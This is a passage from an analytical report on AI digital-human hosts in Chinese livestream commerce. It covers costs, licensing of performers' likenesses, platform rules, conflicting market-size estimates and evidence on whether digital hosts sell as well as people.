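| Product or service | Approximate price or cost | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Making one digital human on JD's platform | Under 100 yuan, down from tens of thousands | Production cost |
| Making a realistic 3D figure with Baidu's Xi Ling 4.0 | From 199 yuan | Entry price, September 2024 |
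| Online software for a small business | 20,000 yuan a year | Industry estimate |
| Custom-built digital human | 500,000 yuan | Industry estimate |
| Drawing a 3D figure on cloud computers | 3 yuan a minute, down from 18 | Industry estimate |

The low prices for making a digital human do not cover the running of its broadcasts. Comparing a 199-yuan offer with a 20,000-yuan subscription therefore requires knowing how many hours of broadcasting each includes, whether the host can answer questions, and who will fix faults late at night.

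### Talent agencies and licensed faces

A brand that wants to use a real person's face needs that person's permission, often obtained through a talent agency. Chinese agencies that manage online presenters are called multi-channel networks (MCNs). They can negotiate a fee for a digital double as they would for an advertisement or a day's filming. The performer can then earn money from a campaign without attending every shoot.

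An ordinary endorsement contract does not automatically give the brand the right to clone the performer. 黄 advises brands to get permission for the face, voice and performing style, and for any real name, stage name or nickname that identifies the person. When an agency signs for a performer, the brand also has to check that the performer has personally given separate consent.

The licence should set limits on time, territory, platforms, brands and products. 黄 also recommends that it state whether the company may train new models on the performer's data or generate further content. Without such limits, a presenter who agreed to a week of livestreams selling lipstick might find their digital double selling medicine a year later.

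The end of the contract causes the most trouble, because the brand may still have hundreds of videos online and the vendor may still have a model of the presenter's voice. 黄 recommends agreeing in advance what happens to old footage and model data, and how to take the digital human offline if the person it is modelled on withdraws consent. A sensible fee would also reflect how much work the digital human might take away from the presenter. Presenters who are normally paid by the hour have good reason to charge more for a digital human that can run all night.

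### What does a month of broadcasting cost?

In this example, a shop broadcasts for eight hours a day over 30 days, a total of 240 hours. It could use two human presenters, each working a four-hour shift per day, or one digital host.

The example assumes that:

- a presenter costs 100 yuan an hour, including employment costs;
- an assistant or supervisor costs 50 yuan an hour and is present throughout;
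- a studio and lighting cost 3,000 yuan a month;
- updating the script and product details takes ten hours a month at 100 yuan an hour; and
- the digital host is a flat video figure, and the 20,000-yuan annual subscription covers its creation and unlimited broadcasting.

The subscription price comes from Meta-Guide. The wages, hours and studio cost are illustrative, and a shop in Shanghai would probably pay more than one in a small town.

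| Monthly cost in yuan | Human presenters | Digital host |
|---|---|---|
| Presenters | 24,000 | 0 |
| Assistant or supervisor | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Studio and lighting | 3,000 | 0 |
| Script and product updates | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software | 0 | 1,667 |
| **Total** | **40,000** | **14,667** |

The digital host costs 63% less. Neither total includes advertising, platform commission, returns or the products themselves.

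JD claims a bigger saving, saying a digital livestream costs a tenth as much as one with a human host. In this example, a tenth would be 4,000 yuan, which leaves 1,333 yuan for supervision after software and updates, so one supervisor would have to watch nine streams at once. That might be manageable for prepared video with stored answers, but it would be risky for digital hosts that generate their own replies.

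For a 3D host, the vendor may charge separately for cloud rendering. At three yuan a minute, 240 hours of rendering cost 43,200 yuan and raise the monthly total to 57,867 yuan, well above the cost of the human presenters. At the earlier price of 18 yuan a minute, rendering alone would have cost 259,200 yuan.

A stream with human presenters costs more but can still be more profitable if it sells enough. If the shop makes 30 yuan of gross profit on every 100 yuan of sales, the human presenters have to sell about 350 yuan more an hour than the flat digital host to cover their extra cost. A popular presenter of expensive face cream might do that with two or three extra orders, while a presenter selling ten-yuan socks would need 35 extra orders.

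The case for a digital host is stronger when a shop adds hours at night. Once the shop has paid for its studio and subscription, another hour costs 150 yuan with a human presenter and assistant, or 50 yuan with a digital host and supervisor. At the same 30% profit rate, the shop needs 500 yuan of sales to cover that hour with the human presenter and 167 yuan with the digital host. Paying staff extra for night work would raise both figures.

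### What the platforms allow

Platform rules can change this calculation by requiring staff, reducing a host's audience or blocking the stream. The big platforms have quite different rules.

Taobao is the most welcoming of the five main platforms. By 2024 it allowed digital hosts but required their vendors to be certified, according to Meta-Guide. This favours established vendors over resellers with a free program. Since March 2025, Taobao and Tmall have also had rules against AI-generated product pictures that misrepresent the goods. 李宇彤 reports that their detection software had already blocked nearly 100,000 such pictures when the companies announced the rules.

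Douyin allows digital hosts only under human supervision, a rule it has had since May 2023, when it banned livestreams run entirely by AI. According to Tsinghua University's media page, Douyin's labelling policy dates from the same period, a few weeks after the first Chinese draft rules on generative AI. The supervision rule is expensive for a small shop. In the monthly example, the supervisor accounts for 12,000 yuan of the digital host's total cost of 14,667 yuan, so cheaper software would save little more.

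Douyin has stricter rules for restaurants, hotels, beauty salons and other local services. 紫牛新闻's *抖音生活服务升级AIGC创作规范，倡导真人真实探店、真心分享、真诚种草* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that the platform is targeting virtual characters that replace people in reviews of supposed visits. Creators can use AI to improve lighting or present information, but not to replace a real visit or a customer's opinion, and they must label AI-generated material.

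Douyin may warn offenders, stop recommending their posts or hide the posts from everyone else. It can also reduce their credit score or stop them from promoting products. These rules do not cover ordinary shopping livestreams, so a digital host can still describe a product such as lipstick on Douyin, though it shouldn't claim to have personally enjoyed something like a hotel breakfast.

Douyin adds another check on licensed celebrity doubles. In June 2026 it announced a tool that lets presenters register their names and faces and keep a list of the accounts and shops allowed to use them. The tool had covered more than 180 leading presenters and blocked 92,000 accounts, 李宇彤 reports. The article also says that permissions change often and platforms struggle to keep up. A brand with a valid contract could still have its advertisement blocked if the presenter's agency forgets to add it to the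 list.

Xiaohongshu distinguishes digital personas from accounts run entirely by AI. In February 2026 the platform said it would reduce the reach of AI posts that creators had not labelled (Dou, *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash*, 2026). In March it announced permanent bans for accounts run entirely by AI (TechNode, *Xiaohongshu targets AI managed accounts in push to clean up content*, 2026).

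Since August 2026, an account built around a digital human has also had to show an "AI virtual human" tag on its profile. 新快报's *小红书AI治理规则升级* (2026) reports that Xiaohongshu promises not to reduce the reach of accounts that identify themselves, and may give good creators early access to new AI tools. Accounts that hide their identity can lose reach or face other penalties. A brand can keep a virtual influencer if it uses the tag and people run the account, but a network of automated accounts risks a permanent ban.

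The enforcement problem is large. During 2026 Xiaohongshu was adding labels to more than 300,000 undeclared AI posts a day. Most of those posts were probably not digital humans, but many creators evidently either overlook the rule or think the platform won't catch them.

Kuaishou withdrew traffic support from digital human streams in June 2024, according to Meta-Guide. Shops could still broadcast, but could no longer count on the platform to send them viewers. At 250 viewers an hour, the digital host in the monthly example would reach 60,000 viewers for about 0.24 yuan each. Halving the audience would double the cost per viewer. The policy is a little awkward for Kuaishou because its own Nuwa software once supported more than 2,200 digital human livestreams at once.

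WeChat Channels, the video service inside Tencent's messaging app, is the least open to digital humans. Le, in *Tencent’s WeChat breaks ranks to ban digital influencers in live streaming*, describes a draft rule that would prohibit digital hosts and class the use of AI in livestreams as low-quality content. Meta-Guide dates the policy to June 2024. According to Zheng (2026), in *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside*, WeChat also banned content made entirely by automated programs in April 2026, but it still supports tools that help human creators.

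The livestream policies of Taobao, Kuaishou and WeChat Channels all date from 2024, so a shop should check the platform's current merchant terms before buying a year's subscription. Tencent restricts digital hosts on WeChat, but it also sells software for making digital humans and owns 16.59% of Silicon Intelligence.

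## How large is the industry, and how fast is it growing?

Chinese digital human vendors probably earned between 2.4 billion and 5.2 billion yuan in 2025. Published estimates of the "digital human market" for the same year reach 640 billion yuan, because some include business that digital humans generate for other companies. Forecasts that focus on the vendors imply growth of about 40% a year to the end of the decade, but the largest specialist vendor grew by only 20% in 2025.

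One of the most widely cited narrow estimates, from IDC, put the Chinese market at 4.12 billion yuan in 2024, up 85.3% in a year, and expected it to exceed 25 billion by 2029 (Cang, 2025, *Market for AI 'digital humans' to skyrocket*). Silicon Intelligence's listing document of May 2026 gives a lower estimate of 2 billion yuan for vendors' 2024 revenue. The estimate is from China Insights Consultancy (CIC), which the vendor paid 500,000 yuan for a report on the industry. The latest narrow estimate is 5.24 billion yuan for 2025, from the blue book by the national standards institute and Ocean Engine. The financial news site 东方财富网 carried the figure in October 2026.

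The broad estimates are much higher. *2025年中国数字人产业发展报告*, by the research company iiMedia Research, values the "core" market at 33.92 billion yuan in 2024 and the market that digital humans "drive" at 478.53 billion. The company's *2026-2027年中国虚拟数字人产业发展与消费行为洞察报告* gives higher figures for 2025. SenseTime's *大模型赋能下的AI2.0数字人平台* (2024) cites an estimate of 35.5 billion yuan for 2023 from the consultancies Frost & Sullivan and LeadLeo. Asia News Network reports a forecast of 270 billion yuan by 2030 from QbitAI, a Chinese technology information service, but gives no starting figure.

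| Publisher and date | What it counts | Base year | Value, billion yuan | Forecast, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC, 2025 and 2026 | Vendors' revenue from "digital human agents" | 2024 | 2.0 | 15.5 by 2030 |
| IDC, June 2025 | AI digital humans | 2024 | 4.12 | About 25 by 2029 |
| Blue book, October 2026 | AI digital humans | 2025 | 5.24 | None |
| Frost & Sullivan and LeadLeo, in SenseTime's 2024 report | Digital humans | 2023 | 35.5 | 68 by 2027 |
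| iiMedia, 2025 | Core market | 2024 | 33.92 | 93.56 by 2030 |
| iiMedia, 2025 | Driven market | 2024 | 478.53 | 1,046.86 by 2030 |
| iiMedia, 2026 | Core market | 2025 | 48.06 | 93.56 by 2030 |
| iiMedia, 2026 | Driven market | 2025 | 640.27 | 1,046.86 by 2030 |
| QbitAI, reported July 2025 | "Virtual human" market | None | None | 270 by 2030 |

### Why the figures are so far apart

iiMedia's core figure for 2024 is 8.2 times IDC's and about 17 times CIC's. Most of the difference probably comes from whose revenue each publisher counts.

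Suppose the cosmetics brand pays 20,000 yuan for its digital host and 100,000 yuan to an agency for scripts and promotion, then sells 3 million yuan of lipstick. An estimate of vendor revenue would include only the 20,000 yuan. A broader estimate might add the agency's fee, for a total of 120,000 yuan. If it also included the lipstick sales, the total for the same livestream would be 3.12 million yuan.

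*Digital Humans in the Modern Chinese Market*, a Meta-Guide overview, explains the gap similarly. It describes IDC's figure as revenue from software and platforms, and iiMedia's as also including content production, virtual commerce and other downstream services. iiMedia describes the driven market only as the effect of digital humans on related industries, which leaves a lot of room for judgement about whether to count, for example, sales that a shop would have made anyway with a human presenter.

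IDC's estimate probably leaves out some of the businesses that the CAC wants to regulate, because IDC defines digital humans more narrowly. *IDC:2026年中国AI数字人市场规模将达102.4亿元* (郑, 2022) reports that IDC counted only figures that AI generates and drives. That would exclude a 3D character that copies a performer through motion capture, which the draft Measures would cover.

CIC's estimate, on the other hand, may include products that the CAC would not count, because the draft rules do not treat a voice without a face as a digital human. The summary of Silicon Intelligence's listing document includes voice services among the company's sources of revenue. CIC attributes all of the company's 2024 revenue, 655.4 million yuan, to digital human agents, so the market figure evidently includes those voice services.

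Estimates differ even when their definitions are similar. IDC gave Baidu 9.8% of the market, or about 404 million yuan if that share refers to 2024, while CIC put Baidu's digital human revenue at 100 million yuan. CIC doesn't name Silicon Intelligence's competitors, but its "Company K", a Beijing internet search company founded in 2000 and listed on Nasdaq and in Hong Kong, is clearly Baidu. IDC and CIC also disagree on Silicon Intelligence. Its revenue of 655.4 million yuan would be 16% of the market as IDC measured it, enough for first place, but IDC ranked Baidu first, so IDC must have left out a good part of that revenue.

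CIC's figures for competitors look like rough estimates. Three competitors have revenue of exactly 100 million yuan, two have 60 million and two have 50 million. An earlier version of the listing document, from October 2025, described a speech technology company from Anhui as listed in Hong Kong and on Nasdaq. The May version describes it as listed in Shenzhen but still gives its revenue as exactly 100 million yuan.

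Broad estimates of the industry's size can differ widely even when they use the same label. In 2022, two research companies published forecasts of that year's "core market" for virtual idols, which are digital characters that perform and attract fans. iResearch's *中国虚拟偶像行业研究报告* (2022) forecast about 1.3 billion yuan, while iiMedia Research's *2022年中国虚拟人行业发展研究报告* forecast 12.08 billion, more than nine times as much.

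iiMedia's figures for virtual idols may also be the beginning of its present series on digital humans. The core values run from 6.22 billion yuan in 2021 and a forecast of 12.08 billion for 2022, both for virtual idols, to 20.52 billion in 2023 and 33.92 billion in 2024 for digital humans in general. If the two were separate markets, one would expect a jump when iiMedia added bank assistants, customer service staff and digital hosts. There is no obvious jump.

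### The tenfold error

Some English-language sources give figures that are ten times too high because they mistranslate the Chinese unit 亿 (100 million) as "billion". IDC's figure of 41.2亿 yuan for 2024 is 4.12 billion yuan.

Meta-Guide gives it as 41.2 billion, which is ten times too high. Its figures for IDC's 2029 forecast (250.5 billion) and iiMedia's 2024 core market (339.2 billion) are too high by the same factor. The overview dates from April 2026 and discusses the CAC's draft Measures alongside these numbers, so a reader looking for the industry's size could easily pick up the wrong ones.

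The same mistake may affect Meta-Guide's investment total of 110.56 billion yuan across 33 deals in 2024. That would average 3.35 billion yuan per deal, more than the 3.15 billion yuan at which investors valued the whole of Silicon Intelligence. A total of 11.056 billion yuan, or 335 million per deal, is more plausible.

The error also led Meta-Guide to misjudge an earlier forecast. In June 2022 IDC predicted a market of 10.24 billion yuan in 2026, and by 2024 the market had reached 40% of that. Meta-Guide translated the forecast correctly but compared it with the mistaken figure of 41.2 billion for 2024, and concluded that the market had reached four times the forecast two years early.

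IDC's 2022 forecast of 10.24 billion yuan for 2026 was probably too high, even though the market has grown quickly. To reach that figure, the market would have had to grow by 58% a year from 4.12 billion yuan in 2024. If the blue book counts the same market as IDC, sales would have to grow by 95% in 2026 alone. IDC's 2025 forecast implies about 8.5 billion yuan for 2026, 17% below its 2022 forecast, and CIC expects only 3.6 billion.

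### How fast is the market growing?

IDC forecasts that the market will grow about sixfold in five years, from 4.12 billion in 2024 to 25.05 billion. That is an average of 43.5% a year, since (25.05 ÷ 4.12)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.435. Meta-Guide attributes the same rate to IDC, which confirms that 25.05 billion, not 250.5 billion, is the forecast that fits the 2024 figure.

| Estimate and period | Calculation | Annual growth |
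|---|---|---|
| Blue book, 2021–2025 | (5.24 ÷ 1.02)^(1/4) − 1 | 50.5% |
| IDC, 2024–2029 | (25.05 ÷ 4.12)^(1/5) − 1 | 43.5% |
| CIC, 2024–2030 | (15.5 ÷ 2.035)^(1/6) − 1 | 40.3% |
| iiMedia core, 2024–2030 | (93.56 ÷ 33.92)^(1/6) − 1 | 18.4% |
| iiMedia core, 2025–2030 | (93.56 ÷ 48.06)^(1/5) − 1 | 14.3% |
| iiMedia driven, 2024–2030 | (1,046.86 ÷ 478.53)^(1/6) − 1 | 13.9% |
| iiMedia driven, 2025–2030 | (1,046.86 ÷ 640.27)^(1/5) − 1 | 10.3% |
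| Frost & Sullivan and LeadLeo, 2023–2027 | (68 ÷ 35.5)^(1/4) − 1 | 17.6% |

CIC's chart rounds its starting value to 2 billion yuan. Dividing Silicon Intelligence's revenue of 655.4 million yuan by its market share of 32.2% gives a more exact value of 2.035 billion. The blue book gives a growth rate of 52%, which is slightly higher than its figures imply, and rounding can't explain the difference.

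QbitAI's forecast of 270 billion yuan by 2030 cannot go in this table without a starting value. Sales would have to grow 41% a year to reach that level from iiMedia's 2024 figure for the core market. They would have to double every year for six years to reach it from IDC's figure.

The narrow markets are growing faster partly because AI is replacing older ways of making digital humans. The consultancies that SenseTime cites attributed about 35% of the 2023 market (12.4 billion yuan) to generative AI and expected its share to exceed 60% in 2027 (at least 40.8 billion yuan). On those figures, the AI part would grow by about 35% a year and the rest by no more than 4%. A vendor that switches from hand animation to AI adds to the AI market's growth even if its sales don't rise.

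#### What happened in 2025

The blue book's 5.24 billion yuan is the 2025 figure most likely to be an actual figure rather than a forecast. If it is comparable with IDC's 4.12 billion for 2024, the market grew by 27%, well below the average of 43.5% a year that IDC forecast. The market would then need to grow by 48% a year to reach IDC's forecast for 2029.

iiMedia also presents its 2025 figures as results, but they are almost certainly old forecasts. iiMedia Research's *2024年中国虚拟数字人产业发展白皮书* predicted a core market of 48.06 billion yuan and a driven market of 640.27 billion for 2025. Two years later iiMedia reported exactly those amounts as what had happened. A forecaster might hit one such number by luck, but hardly two to four or five digits. Its apparent growth of 42% in the core market in 2025 is therefore not evidence that the market grew by 42%.

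CIC has not replaced its forecast for 2025 either. The October 2025 and May 2026 versions of the listing document both give 2.4 billion yuan, about 18% above the more exact figure for 2024. Growth at Silicon Intelligence, which has almost a third of the market by CIC's count, supports this forecast. The financial news site Finet reports that the company's revenue rose 20% in 2025, to 789 million yuan. Smaller competitors may have grown faster, however.

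IDC and CIC differ on recent growth as well as in their forecasts. IDC reported growth of 85.3% for 2024, while CIC's figures rose from 1.6 billion to about 2 billion yuan, or roughly 25%. The higher rate depends on which vendors and products IDC chose to count.

#### What CIC's forecast assumes

CIC expects growth to speed up after 2025. Its annual figures imply growth of 50% in 2026, 36% in 2027, 39% in 2028, 56% in 2029 and 46% in 2030. Growth often slows as a market gets larger, so the later acceleration in this forecast needs a good explanation.

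CIC expects part of the industry's growth to come from digital copies of particular people, such as experts or relatives. It counts these separately from invented characters with standard jobs, such as virtual hosts. It forecasts that revenue from the copies will rise from about 10 million yuan in 2025 to 3.9 billion in 2030, a quarter of the market. That is growth of 231% a year from a very small base. The draft's rule on separate consent would apply directly to these products.

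CIC also assumes that no industry regulations will have a major effect on the market. The May version of the listing document keeps that assumption, although the CAC had published the draft rules a month earlier. The company's directors say they know of no adverse change that would affect the market data. They may be right that the rules would not reduce sales much, but the forecast is not evidence for this, because CIC assumed it when making the forecast.

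CIC also estimates a potential demand for 81.7 million digital human agents, but this figure is even less useful for estimating future sales. It is the sum of the workforces in entertainment, finance, government, education, retail and healthcare, so CIC seems to assume one digital human for every worker, including teachers. Retail accounts for 24.4 million of the total. The October version described them as retail customer service staff, livestream hosts, copywriters and similar workers, while the May version describes the same number as the professionals the retail industry employs.

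### How much belongs to livestreaming and advertising?

None of the market estimates separates Chinese livestreaming and advertising from other uses of digital humans. The blue book is about internet advertising, but its figure of 5.24 billion yuan covers AI digital humans in general, including bank assistants, museum guides and others that may not be used for selling.

iiMedia's 2026 survey gives some idea of who uses them. E-commerce businesses made up 19.71% of the companies using AI digital humans, the largest group. When iiMedia asked what kinds companies had bought or planned to buy, 34.63% chose virtual customer service staff or advisers and 30.30% chose virtual hosts or presenters. These percentages count companies, not money. A small shop that rents a host for a few thousand yuan has the same weight as a bank that spends a million, so multiplying a market estimate by 19.71% would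 not give the value of the e-commerce part.

iiMedia has a separate estimate for livestream e-commerce with digital humans, but it is global. It puts the market at $49.28 billion in 2024 and expects $76.79 billion in 2026, which implies growth of 25% a year. The 2024 figure is about 350 billion yuan. CIC puts the revenue of all digital human vendors in the world at 4.1 billion yuan that year, so iiMedia must be counting mostly the goods sold and not the software. How much of that trade took place in China is unclear.

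Baidu's results suggest that livestreaming is growing much faster than the rest of the industry, at least for Baidu. iTiger's *Baidu's AI Business Emerges as Core Revenue Driver in Pivotal 2025* reports that the volume of digital human broadcasts on Huiboxing rose by 202% in 2025 and related revenue by 228%. Baidu did not disclose the revenue itself, so this growth may have added little to a market of several billion yuan.

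Baidu's count of more than 100,000 digital hosts is a poor measure of revenue. If each had brought in a 20,000-yuan annual subscription, Huiboxing would have earned 2 billion yuan a year, about five times what IDC's estimate of Baidu's market share implies for all of the company's digital human products. Many of those hosts must have been cheaper, short-lived or free.

### How many digital human companies are there?

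Meta-Guide reports that 413,000 new digital human companies registered in 2024, up 36.9% from the year before. Most of them can't have been making a living from digital humans, because each would have earned less than 10,000 yuan even if they had split IDC's whole 2024 market equally, with nothing left for Baidu or other established vendors.

Counts like this usually come from searching company registers for words in a company's name or its "business scope", the list of activities it registers. Companies often make that list long so they can enter new lines of business later. An advertising agency or software reseller might include digital humans without ever selling one. The registrations therefore show that many companies chose to include the term, and perhaps hoped to enter the business, but not how many have customers. Counts of new registrations also don't account for companies that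 have since closed.

The May 2026 listing document says that hundreds of companies supply digital human agents in China and worldwide. This is a more believable count of working vendors, although Silicon Intelligence has some interest in a definition that excludes tiny competitors. CIC describes the market as highly concentrated, with the five largest vendors taking more than half of the revenue. IDC's figures suggest a much less concentrated market, in which the four largest vendors have a combined share of only 29%.

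Stock market lists overstate the industry's size in a different way, because most of the listed companies' value comes from other businesses. iiMedia Research counts 28 listed companies in the digital human sector, with a combined market value of about 508 billion yuan, more than 120 times IDC's estimate of annual sales. One of them, the speech company iFlytek, spent 1.18 billion yuan on research and development, according to iiMedia's ranking. CIC puts digital human revenue at 100 million yuan for the Anhui speech company, which fits iFlytek's description.

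## Do digital hosts sell as well as people, and does telling viewers matter?

Most digital hosts seem to sell less than people. In the best field evidence, from two retailers on Alibaba's shopping site Tmall, basic digital hosts sold little more than a product page with no host. Those that could answer viewers' questions in real time sold about as much as people. An AI label can reduce sales when it surprises viewers, but it probably matters much less when they can already see that the host is artificial.

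### The two showcase broadcasts

The best-known sales figures come from digital doubles of two famous businessmen. On 16 April 2024, a double of Richard Liu, founder of the retailer JD, appeared in its home appliance and supermarket livestreams. The company's own announcement, *JD.com Debuts AI Digital Representative of Founder Richard Liu During Livestream* (2024), reports more than 20 million views in the first hour and total sales of 50 million yuan. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s JD.com ramps up AI use on its platform*, each session lasted less than an hour, and the double mostly read from a script and answered no questions.

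Luo Yonghao's digital double and a digital co-host presented a broadcast on Baidu's shopping platform on 15 June 2025. TechNode reports that it drew more than 13 million views and generated over 55 million yuan in GMV in a little over six hours. Several categories of electronics and food sold better than they had in May, when Luo first hosted a broadcast there in person.

Luo's own broadcast on 23 May took in more than 50 million yuan in four hours, according to GMT8 Press (2025). His digital double's broadcast was longer, so comparing total sales makes the double look more effective than it was.

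| Broadcast | Length | Views | Sales, yuan | Sales per hour, yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's double, April 2024 | Two sessions, each under an hour | Over 20 million | 50 million | Over 25 million |
| Luo in person, May 2025 | 4 hours | Given only as "over tens of millions" | Over 50 million | About 12.5 million |
| Luo's double, June 2025 | Over 6 hours | Over 13 million | Over 55 million | About 9 million |

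The double sold about a quarter less per hour than Luo had in person, even with the help of the "618" shopping festival. The comparison covers only one pair of broadcasts, and the offers may have been quite different, but it hardly supports the claim that the double was a better salesman than Luo.

An ordinary shop can't expect totals like these. The first reason is that many viewers already knew Liu or Luo. SHINE's *CEO's digital avatar makes sales pitch during JD livestream* reports that Liu's sessions attracted people eager to see what an AI avatar looked like, as well as bargain hunters. JD offered steep discounts, lucky draws and a promotion involving tickets for the Euro 2024 football tournament.

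Both companies also had good reason to send as many viewers as possible to the streams. JD sells digital hosts to merchants. It was also trying to catch up with rivals that had spent years cultivating popular presenters, as TechNode's *JD introduces avatar of founder Richard Liu to promote goods* (2024) explains. Liu's avatar returned the following week for about 40 minutes of an 11-hour event, which TechNode's *JD pushes livestreaming appearances of founder Richard Liu’s avatar* (2024) interprets as a way to generate headlines and hype.

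JD's engineers gave Liu's double attention that a shop with a rented host does not get. They first trained its voice on Liu's speeches, found the result too formal for selling groceries, and switched to recordings of casual conversation. They also worked on Liu's regional accent and habit of running words together.

Finally, the totals count orders, and neither JD's announcement nor Asia News Network's account of the two broadcasts gives a figure for returns.

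JD's digital hosts averaged about 250 viewers an hour during the 2024 festival. At that rate, a shop would have to broadcast continuously for almost six years to reach 13 million viewers.

### Ordinary hosts on Tmall

Yahui Liu of Nanjing Audit University, Yanwen Wang of the University of British Columbia and two colleagues studied digital hosts in more typical conditions. They first compared sales of 328 products from a popular fashion retailer on Tmall before and after the retailer introduced digital hosts. Digital hosts promoted 72 of the products, human hosts promoted 74, and the other 182 had no host, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025).

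The human hosts raised sales significantly. The digital hosts did slightly better than no host, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to the abstract in Nanjing Audit University's *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper* (2025). The difference could therefore be due to chance. Wang told UBC News that there was "no lift in sales at all" without better interaction. That is a little too strong, because a study of only 72 products could easily have missed a modest gain.

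This part of the study was not a randomised experiment. If the retailer gave its most promising new dresses to human presenters, those dresses might have sold better anyway. Comparing sales before and after removes lasting differences between products, such as one dress always being more popular, but not the effect of a trend that was about to make a dress fashionable.

In the second part, the team ran a randomised field experiment with a new online grocery retailer on Tmall. They started with a basic cartoon-like host and added features to see which increased sales.

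| Added feature | Change in number of products sold | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Better real-time answers to questions | +25% | +86% |
| Lottery with prizes for viewers | +17% | +70% |
| More human voice or appearance | Smaller gain | Smaller gain |

Only the digital hosts with better answers matched the sales of human hosts. A lottery helped almost as much, but a human host could hold one too.

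Revenue rose much faster than the number of products sold. If both figures describe the same orders, the average product sold with real-time answers cost about 49% more than before (1.86 ÷ 1.25 = 1.49). This may be because people will buy cheap noodles without asking anything but want to know more before spending 200 yuan on a box of imported fruit. But that does not explain why the lottery produced a similar increase of 45%.

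These results may underestimate today's best hosts. The journal's reference number for the paper dates from 2023, so the hosts it studied were probably much less capable than those on Taobao Live since July 2025, when Alibaba introduced its new question-answering model. But many small shops still rent the cheapest hosts, and the older results probably apply quite well to those.

#### Person or machine in the same slot?

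A clean comparison would randomly assign a human or a digital host to the same livestream room, selling the same products at the same hours. The fashion study found that people sell more, but it compares different products, so that finding is less certain. The grocery experiment has a better design, but it covers only one new retailer, whose human presenters may not yet have had a following.

Vendors make much bigger claims. Alexandre Ouairy, whose company PLTFRM has put about 30 digital hosts on Chinese shopping sites, told 404 Media that the hosts consistently outsell people. The printer company Brother, a PLTFRM customer, said its digital host sold $2,500 worth of printers in its first two hours and that livestream sales had risen 30% since the switch to a digital host.

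But 404 Media reports that the digital host works day and night, even when nobody is watching. If Brother's human presenters worked eight hours a day, the digital host sold 30% more in three times as many hours, which is less than half as much per hour. That could still be good business for Brother because the extra hours cost little, but the higher total would not mean that the digital host was better at selling printers.

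China Internet Watch's *China’s livestream boom just went fully digital* reports Baidu's claim that its digital hosts raised average GMV by 62%, but does not say whether the comparison is with human presenters, no broadcast, or the same shops a year earlier.

#### Is it better than an empty room?

Realistically, many shops would not broadcast at three in the morning without a digital host. JD recommends digital hosts for the hours after human presenters have gone home, and says they raise the order conversion rate (the share of viewers who buy) by 30%.

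JD's own figure is a 30% increase in the conversion rate, which would, for example, raise a rate of 2% to 2.6%. HKUST's *China Retail & E-commerce Weekly Update* (2024), a trade bulletin on a Hong Kong university's website, reports the figure as a conversion rate of "more than 30%" in non-peak hours. That is far less plausible, because it would mean that almost one viewer in three placed an order.

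The same bulletin puts the GMV of JD's digital hosts at nearly 10 billion yuan across more than 5,000 brands, or about 2 million yuan per brand, but does not give the period this covers. The total is also hard to reconcile with the 700 million yuan that Meta-Guide reports for JD in 2025.

JD doesn't explain how it measured the 30% increase, and the fashion study found no significant gain over having no host. Both could be right if digital hosts help at night but not during the day. Or JD may have counted shoppers who would have bought from the product page anyway. A shop can test whether its digital host adds sales by switching it off on randomly chosen nights and comparing the whole shop's sales, not just livestream orders.

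The difference affects whether a night broadcast is profitable. In the earlier monthly example, an extra hour with a digital host and supervisor needed 167 yuan of additional sales to cover its cost. If the livestream takes 300 yuan of orders but 200 yuan would have come through the product page anyway, only 100 yuan is additional, and the shop loses money on that hour.

### Adding AI to a human broadcast

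Results look better when AI helps a human presenter. Si Xie of George Mason University analysed more than 70,000 Chinese livestreams and found that sales rose by about 18% when sellers introduced an AI assistant, according to *Would you rather buy from a cuddly chatbot, or the “Lipstick King”?* (Costello College of Business, 2025). These assistants are often animated characters that chat with viewers while the presenter talks.

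A large randomised experiment on a leading livestream platform found a much smaller gain of 3%. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, since the assistants may have differed, but randomisation makes the 3% easier to interpret.

 Sellers who adopt an AI assistant early may also be improving their livestreams in other ways, which would inflate the 18%.

The randomised experiment is also valuable because it measured returns. The assistant answered viewers' questions by text chat and reduced the return rate by 12.55%, apparently because shoppers knew more about what they were buying. If 30% of orders normally come back, the rate would fall to about 26%. For every 100 orders before, the shop would now have 103, and customers would keep 76 instead of 70. Most of that gain would come from fewer returns, which GMV does not show.

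A digital host that answers questions well could reduce returns for the same reason as a text assistant. It could also increase them if it gives wrong answers or if the generated video makes a dress look better than it is. The published summaries of the Tmall research include no results for returns or complaints, so it is still unclear whether fully digital broadcasts have either effect.

In Xie's data, the 18% gain shrank over time. Xie attributes this to improvements in the software rather than to viewers getting bored with the assistant. As it improved, viewers got their answers sooner and left, so they had less time to buy on impulse. Xie suggests that the software's owners might adjust how fast it learns to keep viewers engaged for longer. This could help sellers but would make the assistant less useful to shoppers.

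Wang recommends another arrangement, in which one person supervises several digital hosts and takes over when viewers ask something difficult. JD says its software handles 70% of routine questions without help. If each livestream received 20 routine questions an hour, a supervisor of nine livestreams would have to answer the remaining 54, or almost one a minute. That is possible if the questions are simple ones about delivery, but it leaves little time to check the software's other answers.

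### Which products and styles suit a digital host?

Digital hosts seem better suited to selling search goods, which shoppers can judge from facts, than experience goods, which they have to try. A shopper can compare two memory cards by capacity and speed, but has to smell a perfume. 王, 徐 and colleagues tested this in *电商主播类型对消费者购买行为的影响* with one behavioural experiment and two eye-tracking experiments. People were more willing to buy search goods than experience goods from an AI host. With a human host, the type of product made no significant difference.

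The researchers attribute the effect to empathy, meaning how much viewers feel they share the host's experience. This makes sense for a perfume, because the digital host has never smelled it. One of the five researchers works for iFlytek, which sells digital human technology, but the result does not obviously help the company, since it discourages using the technology for a whole class of products.

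JD recommends its hosts for products that need long explanations, such as nursing beds, electric wheelchairs and oxygen concentrators. These are closer to search goods, so the advice is consistent with the experiments. But JD says its hosts' personalised recommendations are 90% accurate, and a wrong answer about an oxygen concentrator could do far more harm than one about a memory card.

The evidence on appearance is less consistent. *Who Sells Better?* finds that a digital human with a highly realistic face and voice sold more than a cartoon presenter across a range of products. The theory is that realism helps most with products people buy for pleasure or judge with their senses. In the Tmall grocery experiment, improving the host's appearance helped less than improving its answers. Xie instead recommends replacing humanlike hosts with cute mascots that viewers can't bring themselves to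 leave.

The grocery experiment is the most useful guide for a shop with a limited budget, because it tested both looks and answers with the same retailer. It suggests paying for better answers before better looks.

#### Hard selling

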